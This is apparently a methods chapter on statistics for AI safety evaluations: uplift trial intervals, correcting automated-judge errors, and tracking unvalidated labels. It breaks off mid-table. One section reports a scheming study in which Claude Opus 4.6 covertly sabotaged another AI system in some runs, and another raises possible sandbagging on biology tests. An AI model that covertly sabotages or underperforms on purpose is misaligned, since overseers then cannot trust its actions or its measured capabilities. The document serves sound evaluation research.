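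*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in biology, which found no significant difference on its main outcome. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

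The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without one (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, but a regulator can't work out from that alone how much uplift the trial can rule out.

### The interval and the threshold of concern

A confidence interval for the difference does answer that question. With so few successes, the method matters. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which starts from a Wilson interval for each group, a range for a single proportion that works well with small counts. These intervals run from 2.0% to 12.6% with a model and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. The upper limit on the difference is then

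d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²],

where d is the observed difference, p₁ and u₁ are the observed rate and its upper limit with a model, and p₂ and l₂ are the observed rate and its lower limit without one. In percentage points, this is −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²), or 6.9. The matching lower limit is −9.9.

The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of −8.8 to 6.1 points instead. Doubling the internet group's success rate would add 6.6 points, which is outside this interval, so using it would wrongly suggest that the trial had ruled out a doubling.

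An evaluator compares the upper limit with the smallest uplift that would be worrying. This trial rules out the 15-point uplift that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted (27% with a model, 12% without). It doesn't rule out an uplift of 5 points, so if that is the threshold of concern, the result is inconclusive, even though the group with a model did slightly worse.

The threshold could also be a ratio. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial narrowly rules out a tripling but not a doubling. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 would add almost 11 points, which the interval for the difference excludes. The two intervals are still consistent because the true rate without a model may be lower than 6.6%. For example, a rise from 4% to 10% is 2.5-fold but only 6 points.

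### The minimum detectable effect

Before a study begins, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a design of a given size would detect with a stated probability. If this effect is well above the threshold of concern, a null result is unlikely to rule out a difference large enough to cause concern.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. With about 75 people per group, they would have a 90% chance of detecting that 21.6-point difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had expected from their pilots and expert advisers. Starting from the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

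After the data are collected, the confidence interval is a better guide than the trial's statistical power. The trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing a rise to 17%, but its interval excludes a rise that large. The 95% confidence level allows for the possibility that the group with a model did worse by chance.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test, like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for a single rate, reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference between the groups is at least a margin, Δ, in either direction. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −Δ or lower and one against +Δ or higher, and claims equivalence only if both reject at the 5% level. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

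When the only concern is that a model helps too much, the evaluator needs only the test against +Δ. This is a non-inferiority test, the "no worse than" design used in drug trials.

For the laboratory trial, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of −8.3 to 5.4 points. The result would pass both kinds of test with a margin of 10 points and fail both with a margin of 5. These margins are illustrations, because Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit and set no margin. Choosing a margin of 6 points after seeing the upper limit of 5.4 would not be a valid test, because the limit would already be known to fall within the margin.

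Ruling out even a small uplift takes a large trial. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial would need about 300 people per group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of showing that uplift is below 5 percentage points.

In drug trials, researchers can base the margin on how much the established drug is known to help. Uplift trials have no comparable benchmark, and Hong and colleagues note that no consensus exists on how much help to novices would be meaningful. The right margin depends on how many people might attempt the harmful task, how many would succeed anyway and how much damage one success could do. If 1,000 people tried, a 5-percentage-point uplift would mean 50 more successes. A developer hoping for a null result has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so a regulator or an independent body should set it before the trial. Publishing the interval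 lets readers who disagree with the margin apply a different one.

### When almost everyone fails

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. This creates a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that help with part of it barely changes the final result. A model could have helped many participants get from the first step to the second-to-last without changing the main outcome.

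A floor effect can also make an upper limit look more reassuring than it should. If nobody in either group had succeeded, Newcombe's method would have given an upper limit of 4.8 points on the uplift, lower than the limit from the real data. An impossible task would give the same result for any model, however helpful. The interval only describes uplift on the task as set, so readers also need evidence that the task left room for help to matter (assay sensitivity). A third group with human tutors could have served as a positive control, but the trial had only two groups.

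The separate tasks provide some of this evidence. The table shows how much higher the success rate was with a model.

| Task | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
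| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, but several of the intervals include a large uplift. The trial cannot rule out that a model tripled the success rate for producing a virus.

Growing cells was the only core task that most people managed. The group with a model succeeded at it about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with a model and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). These results suggest that the trial could detect help on an easier task, but the evidence is modest because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

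They also split the four tasks that followed the volume measurements into 22 steps. The group with a model had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. The estimated probability that access helped people progress further, from a statistical model, was between 81% and 96% for each task.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted another model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimate that access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

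Pooling uses more of the data than the nine completions, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. An analysis chosen after seeing the results also deserves less trust than one chosen in advance. The models more likely helped a little than not at all, and a doubling is still possible.

### How well people used the models

The trial measured what novices achieved with a model, and that depends on how well they use it. They had four hours of training with language models before the trial and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

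This could mean that better users would have gained more, or that the models could not have helped much more. There is some evidence for each. People who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate is imprecise. When assembling DNA, participants with a model requested their first materials sooner but were no quicker to request the correct ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. But participants could not study outside their four-hour sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

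Other departures from the plan tend to hide uplift too. The main analysis counts 25 people who dropped out or attended too few sessions as failures, which makes the groups look more alike. The upper limit on uplift for the core sequence rises from 6.9 points in the main analysis to 8.2 points among those who attended enough sessions. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

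The upper limit also applies only to models from mid-2025, not to those of late 2026. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived in the seventh week of the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The internet group's results should stay useful for longer, since they show how far novices got without a model.

### What the trial's leader learned

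One of the trial's leaders writes in a post for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the baseline was one of the trial's main benefits, since experts had disagreed about what novices could do alone. The post also reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The interval supports some revision because it excludes the 15-point uplift that forecasters expected.

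Companies usually have days or a few weeks between training a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are a good guide. This would make sense only for releases that a company can reverse, where it could strengthen the safeguards if a later trial found a problem.

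The trial was harder to staff than to fund. It cost $1.9 million, between the costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it needed a dedicated team of four for more than a year. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The post therefore recommends piloting such studies now.

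The author also warns that trials may underestimate real-world risk, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model and outside developers may later build tools that make it more useful. Policymakers should therefore not rely on trials alone. Companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

### A table that discloses what nulls can miss

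*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a study of AI agents, is unusually clear about the limits of its null differences. Its monitor warns an agent when a software tool's result looks wrong and lists other tools to try. The monitor raised the share of tasks that agents completed after a hidden fault, and the researchers then varied one feature at a time to find out why. For six comparisons that showed little or no difference, they published the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. The table adds the intervals they report elsewhere. All differences are in percentage points.

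| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Observed difference | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning or general warning | 114 | −2.6 | −11.4 to 6.1 | 18 |
| Always verifying results or not | 114 | +2.6 | −2.6 to 7.9 | 19 |
| Monitor on or off, no fault present | 114 | 0.0 | −5.3 to 5.3 | 17 |
| Warning at the fault or later | 114 | +0.9 | −4.4 to 6.1 | 18 |
| Warning without a tool list or no warning | 114 | +0.9 | −6.1 to 7.9 | 18 |
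| Monitor on or off, inconsistent totals in shop data | 50 | 0.0 | −16.0 to 16.0 | 23 |

Panthi and Abdelfattah state beside the table that the null results don't show that the groups are equivalent. A reader who saw only the observed differences might otherwise conclude that these features don't matter.

Most of the intervals are narrower than the minimum detectable effects would lead one to expect, probably because the simulations used to calculate those effects used a higher rate of disagreement between paired runs. On fault-free tasks, for example, five runs succeeded only with the monitor, five succeeded only without it, and the other 104 pairs had matching outcomes. The data therefore give some evidence against an average harm of more than about 5 points on these tasks, even though the design could not reliably detect harms below 17 points. Reporting both figures helps readers avoid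 dismissing such a result or reading too much into it.

The second row has a different weakness, because the agents made only 19 verification reads across the 114 pairs, so most runs involved little or no verification. A null result for always verifying results therefore doesn't show that verification is useless, just as we can learn little from the laboratory trial about how a model affects people who hardly used it.

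### A stricter threshold and what it costs

In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposed 33 guidelines for such trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should choose in advance one primary outcome, the minimum detectable effect, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They should check for floor effects in a pilot and publish effect sizes with confidence intervals and exact p-values. They should not read a non-significant result as no effect without knowing the study's power and precision. Those who expect little or no effect could use equivalence tests. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

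Their most demanding proposal is to require p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims about AI. Direct replications and very large preregistered studies may use less strict thresholds. The aim is to prevent false findings from setting precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data.

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 means more missed effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level (two-sided) has only a 50% chance at 0.005. Restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants. The laboratory trial would have needed about 140 people per group to keep 90% power for its planned comparison in a two-sided test at 0.005.

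That trade-off makes sense when a false alarm is the worse mistake, such as when a company claims that its product makes workers more productive. When the worry is a missed harm, the stricter threshold makes it easier to report "no significant uplift" about a model that does help attackers. The guidelines also suggest planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. An effect of 0.3 would raise a 6.6% baseline to roughly 16%, so a study planned this way could easily miss an uplift of 5 percentage points.

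Evaluators can avoid this by applying the strict threshold to the claim of safety. With a lower threshold in a non-inferiority test, the developer needs more evidence to claim that uplift is below the margin. For the laboratory trial, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the one-sided upper limit on uplift from 5.4 to 10.2 points, so the result would narrowly fail even with a margin of 10.

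## Correcting results for errors by automated judges

Few AI evaluations have an outcome as easy to check as whether a cell culture has grown. Evaluators usually have an automated judge label thousands of replies or transcripts, and the judge's mistakes affect the reported rate. If the evaluators know how often the judge errs in each direction, they can correct the rate.

### How misses and false alarms distort a rate

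When an automated judge misses unsafe replies, the model looks safer than it is. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tried a detector that searches replies for fixed strings of text. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

False alarms raise the measured rate of unsafe responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, people checked a judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless remarks on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. If 2% of a model's responses were unsafe, a judge with these error rates would flag about 15%.

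As before, the flagged rate is true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. Evaluators have to use the right denominators for the error rates they put into it. *SARSteer* gives its judge's false negative rate as 3 in 500, but the formula uses the share of unsafe responses that the judge missed, which is 3 in 186.

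In an invented example, a judge flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts (2%) as sabotage. The table shows what the true rate would be for judges of different quality.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 98% | 0% |
| 40% | 99% | 2.6% |

If the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, about half of the 20 flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed four or five acts of sabotage. If the specificity were 98%, the judge would flag about 20 transcripts even if the model never sabotaged anything, so the flags would be no evidence of sabotage and the corrected rate would fall to about zero. Lowering the sensitivity from 70% to 40% while keeping the specificity at 99% would nearly double the corrected rate.

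This happens because sabotage is rare, so nearly every transcript is one the judge could flag by mistake. If the judge had flagged half of the transcripts, the same one-point change in specificity would move the corrected rate only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

### Intervals from two samples

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of cases with labels from both people and the judge. The harmful cases in it give the sensitivity and the harmless ones the specificity. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the confidence interval therefore accounts for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration set. Let θ be the corrected rate, p the flagged rate among n test cases, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless calibration cases. The variance of θ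 is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. The researchers first adjust each estimate slightly, as if the samples contained a few more successes and failures, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters, but uncertainty about the specificity counts almost in full. The table shows the method applied to the 20 flags in 1,000 transcripts.

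| Harmful cases caught in calibration | Harmless cases flagged in calibration | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0% to 4.4% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 1 of 100 | 0% to 4.3% |
| 70 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 0% to 3.2% |
| 70 of 100 | 30 of 3,000 | 0.3% to 3.1% |

Adding 900 harmful cases barely changes the interval, but adding 900 harmless ones shortens it considerably. Running the judge on an unlimited number of test transcripts would lower the first row's upper limit only to 3.9%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget between harmless and harmful cases. Here it gives about nine harmless cases for each harmful one, but it assumes an accurate judge. Minimising the variance formula directly for this judge gives about 15 to one.

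A COVID-19 antibody survey shows how much the number of harmless cases used to check a judge can matter. In April 2020, 50 of 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara county, California, tested positive for antibodies. The researchers had measured the test's specificity on 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives a corrected estimate of 0.85%, with an exact interval of 0% to 2.06%, so the data were compatible with no infections at all. With 3,324 negative samples, the interval became 0.68% to 1.87%.

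Cai and colleagues also found that approximate intervals can be too narrow when the specificity is close to 100%. In a simulation with a specificity of 99.6% measured on 371 samples, intervals from a common approximation contained the true rate only 88.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for their exact method. An evaluator whose judge raised one false alarm in 100 calibration cases should therefore prefer an exact method to the formula above.

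*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. The test calculates the flagged rate expected from a model exactly at the threshold, then sets the cut-off below that rate to allow for chance in both samples. For the judge in the first row of the table and a threshold of 5%, a model passes if the judge flags fewer than about 25 of 1,000 transcripts, so the model with 20 flags would pass.

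At a threshold of 1%, the cut-off falls below zero, so even a result with no flags could not pass. When there are no flags, the evaluator can instead use the earlier bound for a clean result, which ignores the specificity and here puts the rate below about 0.6%.

### Weak judges and borrowed calibration

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a common measure of test quality known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate. Any error in the flagged rate or the specificity is also divided by J, so when J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten.

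Evaluators can save a lot of labelling by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for several models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model. Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using Mistral Large to judge whether two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correctly answered exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro.

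On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval of −49 to −19. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed this confident mistake, but the resulting interval of −64 to +53 points was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

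On mathematics questions, the J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, so using the same error rates for both models looked acceptable. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats these checks as warnings that can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. When a check reveals a problem, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

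Safety judges can have the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs were less accurate on other models' outputs and on replies to adversarial attacks, where they often performed close to chance. Suppose the judge in the invented example flags 2% of an old model's transcripts and 3% of a new model's. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the corrected rate of sabotage roughly doubles, from 1.4% to 2.9%. But if the new model's writing style lowers the judge's specificity to 98%, its corrected rate is 1.5%, almost the same as the old model's.

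### Why agreement and reliability are not accuracy

Many papers support their judge with a measure of agreement instead of its error rates. Agreement can hide a judge's failure to detect anything, as with the Llama grader described earlier, which found no compliant replies. In the example, a judge that never flags anything would agree with people on about 98.6% of transcripts, as often as the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

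Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the judge that never flags anything would score zero. But kappa depends on how common the harm is. With the same error rates, the better judge has a kappa of 0.58 on these transcripts and 0.69 on a set in which half of the cases are harmful. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) add in *Balanced Accuracy* that agreement statistics measure whether two raters are consistent, while evaluators need to know how often the judge is right.

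Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. This suits their purpose of comparing models, because the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J. But it can be a poor way to choose a judge for estimating the rate of a rare harm. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a higher J than the judge in the example (0.80 against 0.69). Yet at a true rate of 1.4%, with a random calibration set and unlimited test transcripts, its corrected estimate would have about five times the variance of the example judge's because of its false alarms.

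Reliability statistics are even worse measures of a judge's error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The answers were built from known claims, so the correct labels were known in advance. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was nearly the same for the judge's labels (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

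A judge that made no mistakes would also have scored 0.52, so the score does not show that this judge is unreliable. In Zhu's simulations, which fixed the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 also does not show the direction of the errors. Compared with the correct labels, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. An evaluator needs both rates to make the correction, and cannot get them without labels known to be right.

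### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can also correct the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, often called PPI. Suppose people read a random 200 of the transcripts and find sabotage in three, while the judge flags five of the same 200. The judge's rate in this sample is one percentage point too high, so the evaluator subtracts one point from the judge's overall rate of 2% and reports 1%.

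*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. If the judge's labels have no predictive value, the estimate uses only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas can be applied to a rare harm and the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, assuming unlimited judged transcripts. The Rogan-Gladen correction then has 1.9 times the variance of having people label a random sample of the same size without the judge, so using the judge with this correction is worse than not using it. PPI has about the same variance as the human labels alone, and PPI++ has 35% less.

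Lee, Zeng and colleagues also found cases where human labels alone were better. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than one based only on human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

PPI requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases under test. Calibration sets for rare harms seldom are, because evaluators deliberately fill them with harmful examples. If half of the calibration cases were harmful, the judge in the example would flag 35.5% of the calibration set, which is 14.5 points too low. PPI would add those 14.5 points to the judge's rate on the test cases and estimate the rate of sabotage at 16.5%, when it is really 1.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still be right on average as long as the judge's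 error rates were the same on the calibration and test cases. Evaluators with a random labelled sample can therefore use PPI++, while those with deliberately collected examples need to use the Rogan-Gladen correction or reweight their sample.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using predictions from a model trained on the same labels used for the correction, because the confidence intervals then become too narrow. Evaluators create the same problem when they rewrite a judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts match the labels in their calibration set.

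### Two faults in one search for scheming

In 2026, researchers tested whether AI models scheme. They gave each model a task in a sandbox, told it in a memo either that it was being evaluated or that it was in real use, and counted its covert actions in both conditions. A model that schemes should act covertly more often when it believes nobody is watching. They found almost no difference, as did colleagues working with other models. But two of the researchers' automated detectors gave seriously misleading results during the study.

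One detector looked for covert actions. In one scenario, a model learned that its developers were about to deploy another AI system, built to carry out cyberattacks, alongside it. The model's own goal was not under threat. The detector found a covert action in only 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and this low rate made the model look nearly indifferent to the harm.

The researchers then built a classifier that labelled the response in each transcript as covert, open or absent. By its count, Opus responded in all 60 runs (95% interval 94% to 100%). It covertly sabotaged the other system in 12% of runs and objected openly in the other 88%, for instance by writing its concerns into its report and recommending against deployment. Another model, Minimax-M3, had scored between 0% and 8% on the covert-action detector across four scenarios, and the researchers had been about to drop it from the study.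 In the scenario with the attack system, it responded in 79% of runs, almost always openly.

The other fault produced a false alarm. OpenAI's o1 seemed to act covertly 40 percentage points more often when it believed it was in real use, the strongest sign of scheming in the project. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some scenarios began with an output file containing an empty list. The scorer checked this file on the model's first turn, before the model had written anything, and recorded a covert violation because the required items were missing. A violation on any turn flagged the whole run. Of the 712 runs affected, 676 were false positives, and the 40-point difference fell to zero after the researchers fixed the scorer.

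The covert-action detector correctly found that Opus had acted covertly in 12% of runs, but it was a mistake to treat that figure as a measure of whether the model had responded at all. The correction formula can't fix this mistake. Even if the detector had perfect sensitivity and specificity when checked against human labels for covert action, the corrected rate would still be 12%. The researchers had to measure something different, so their classifier separated open objections from silence.

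The scorer measured the right thing but had low specificity, which a calibration set would have revealed. Even so, repairing the code was better than applying the formula, because the false alarms depended on whether a model read the file before writing to it, and so their rate could differ between models and conditions. The rule of flagging a whole run for one bad turn is also questionable in general. If a scorer raises a false alarm on 1% of turns, independently, it will flag 18% of harmless runs that last 20 turns.

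The classifier that exposed the first fault also needs checking. The researchers tested it on 35 transcripts they had not used to write its instructions (15 with covert responses, 9 with open responses and 11 with none), and it matched the human label on every one. Because only 11 transcripts had no response, the classifier could still wrongly report a response in up to 24% of such runs, at 95% confidence. That error rate is too low to explain 60 responses in 60 runs, so the finding about Opus holds, but it might explain smaller differences between models.

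One person labelled all 35 transcripts, so perfect agreement means the classifier matches that person's idea of an open objection. Someone else might not count a brief note of concern as one. The researchers call the result encouraging but do not treat it as proof.

### Steps for validating a judge

1. Define the event and its neighbours. For sabotage, that might mean separate labels for covert sabotage, open refusal, honest mistakes and no response.
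2. Read some transcripts before running the judge on everything. The researchers in the scheming case believe that reading ten at the start would have revealed both faults.
3. Divide the human-labelled cases into a set for improving the judge and a set for measuring its errors.
4. Have at least two people label the second set without seeing the judge's answers, and settle their disagreements by a rule written beforehand.
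5. Estimate sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for each model and each kind of harm in the claim. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.
6. Freeze the judge, then report the flagged rate next to the corrected one.
7. Repeat the validation whenever the judge changes.

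The last step can be cheap if the evaluator keeps the labelled cases. When a new version of Jev, a commercial safety judge, came out, Lee, Moon and colleagues (*Jev-as-a-Reward*, 2026) rescored 4,324 cases for 14 cents. The old version had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and the new one passed 29, so the update had not removed the weakness.

The hardest part is usually finding enough true positives. If 1.4% of transcripts contain sabotage, an evaluator would have to read about 6,900 random transcripts to find 100 cases. Planted cases from a model organism are quicker to collect, but they measure the judge's sensitivity only to that kind of sabotage.

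Another way is to sample by the judge's score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) deals with a similar problem, since few of the notes from a central bank's meetings with companies mention wages. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten groups by the classifier's score, read 60 from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 3.4 percentage points with random sampling to 1.4.

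Evaluators should not skip the cases with the lowest scores, because a judge's confident misses are among them. They can't rely on a second judge to find these misses. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, also missed 15. If the two made independent mistakes, it would have missed about three. In a separate set of ten confident misses identified by people, none of the other AI judges, which included frontier models, caught more than one.

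In the invented example, the evaluator could read all 20 flagged transcripts and a random 200 of the 980 that the judge passed. Reading every flagged transcript removes the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on the judge's specificity. Suppose that ten of the flagged transcripts and one of the 200 passed ones contain sabotage. One miss in 200 suggests about five among all 980, so the estimated total is about 15 in 1,000 transcripts, or 1.5%.

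The estimate of the misses is very uncertain. Finding one miss in 200 transcripts is compatible with anything from almost none to about 27 among the 980 that the judge labeled harmless, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to nearly 100%. Reading more of those 980 transcripts would narrow the range.

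## Carrying conditional and unvalidated labels into totals

Evaluators can correct for a judge's mistakes only if they know how often it makes them. In most evaluations, they don't know this for some cases. A run may have ended before the model finished, or the label may come from a judge that nobody has checked. Evaluators often note these problems beside the individual case, then leave the notes out when they add up the results.

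This can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. Suppose a spreadsheet has one row per run and a column that holds 1 for a harmful run, 0 for a clean one and nothing for a run that timed out. Notes in the next column show which zeros came from an unchecked judge. Averaging the ones and zeros ignores the notes and, in most software, skips the blanks. The resulting rate looks the same as one from runs that people had read carefully.

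### What a missing finding can mean

To prevent this, evaluators can give every case without a finding one of five statuses.

| Status | Example | What the case could turn out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Validated negative | A judge with measured error rates called the run clean | Clean, apart from misses at a known rate |
| Unvalidated negative | A judge that nobody has checked on such cases called the run clean | Clean or harmful |
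| Conditional negative | The model failed a hacking task, which shows inability only if it was trying | Whatever follows if the assumption is false |
| Unscored case | The run timed out, the model refused or the evaluators excluded the run | Clean or harmful |
| Untested case | Nobody ran the test in Swahili | Anything, and it is missing from the count |

Conditional negatives differ from unvalidated ones because a single false assumption can overturn all of them at once. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and notes that its results on some biological tests got slightly worse. If the model was sandbagging, it probably did so on many questions.

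A refusal is a clean result when the claim is about what users will receive, but it leaves the case unscored when the claim is about what the model can do.

Leaving out unscored cases can make any rate look better supported than it is. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it finished in a simulated company network built by UK AISI. If it had finished nine runs out of twelve, its success rate over all twelve could be anything from 75% to 100%. One success is enough to prove that GPT-6 Astra can break into the network, so the unfinished runs don't affect that claim. But when an evaluation finds nothing, an unfinished run might have contained the only finding.

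Untested cases are easy to overlook because they have no row in the data. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so nobody should count METR's work as a clean result on either question.

### From single labels to a range

Evaluators can carry the statuses into a total in four steps:

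1. Keep the status of each label in the data, together with the judge's version and any assumption the label depends on.
2. Calculate the total twice, once with every doubtful case resolved in favour of the claim and once with every doubtful case resolved against it.
3. Add sampling error to both results.
4. Narrow the range only with an assumption that the report states and the evaluators have tested.

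The data should include the judge's version because labels from different judges may not mean the same thing. In notes on its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally should not compare the new safety scores directly with those in older reports.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 400 times and finds no sabotage. People have read 370 of the runs closely and confirmed that they are clean. Another 18 timed out, and an unvalidated judge labeled the remaining 12 clean. The observed rate is 0% if the 30 doubtful runs are all clean and 7.5% if they all contain sabotage. The table adds sampling error, treating the runs as independent.

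| Treatment of the doubtful runs | Observed result | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
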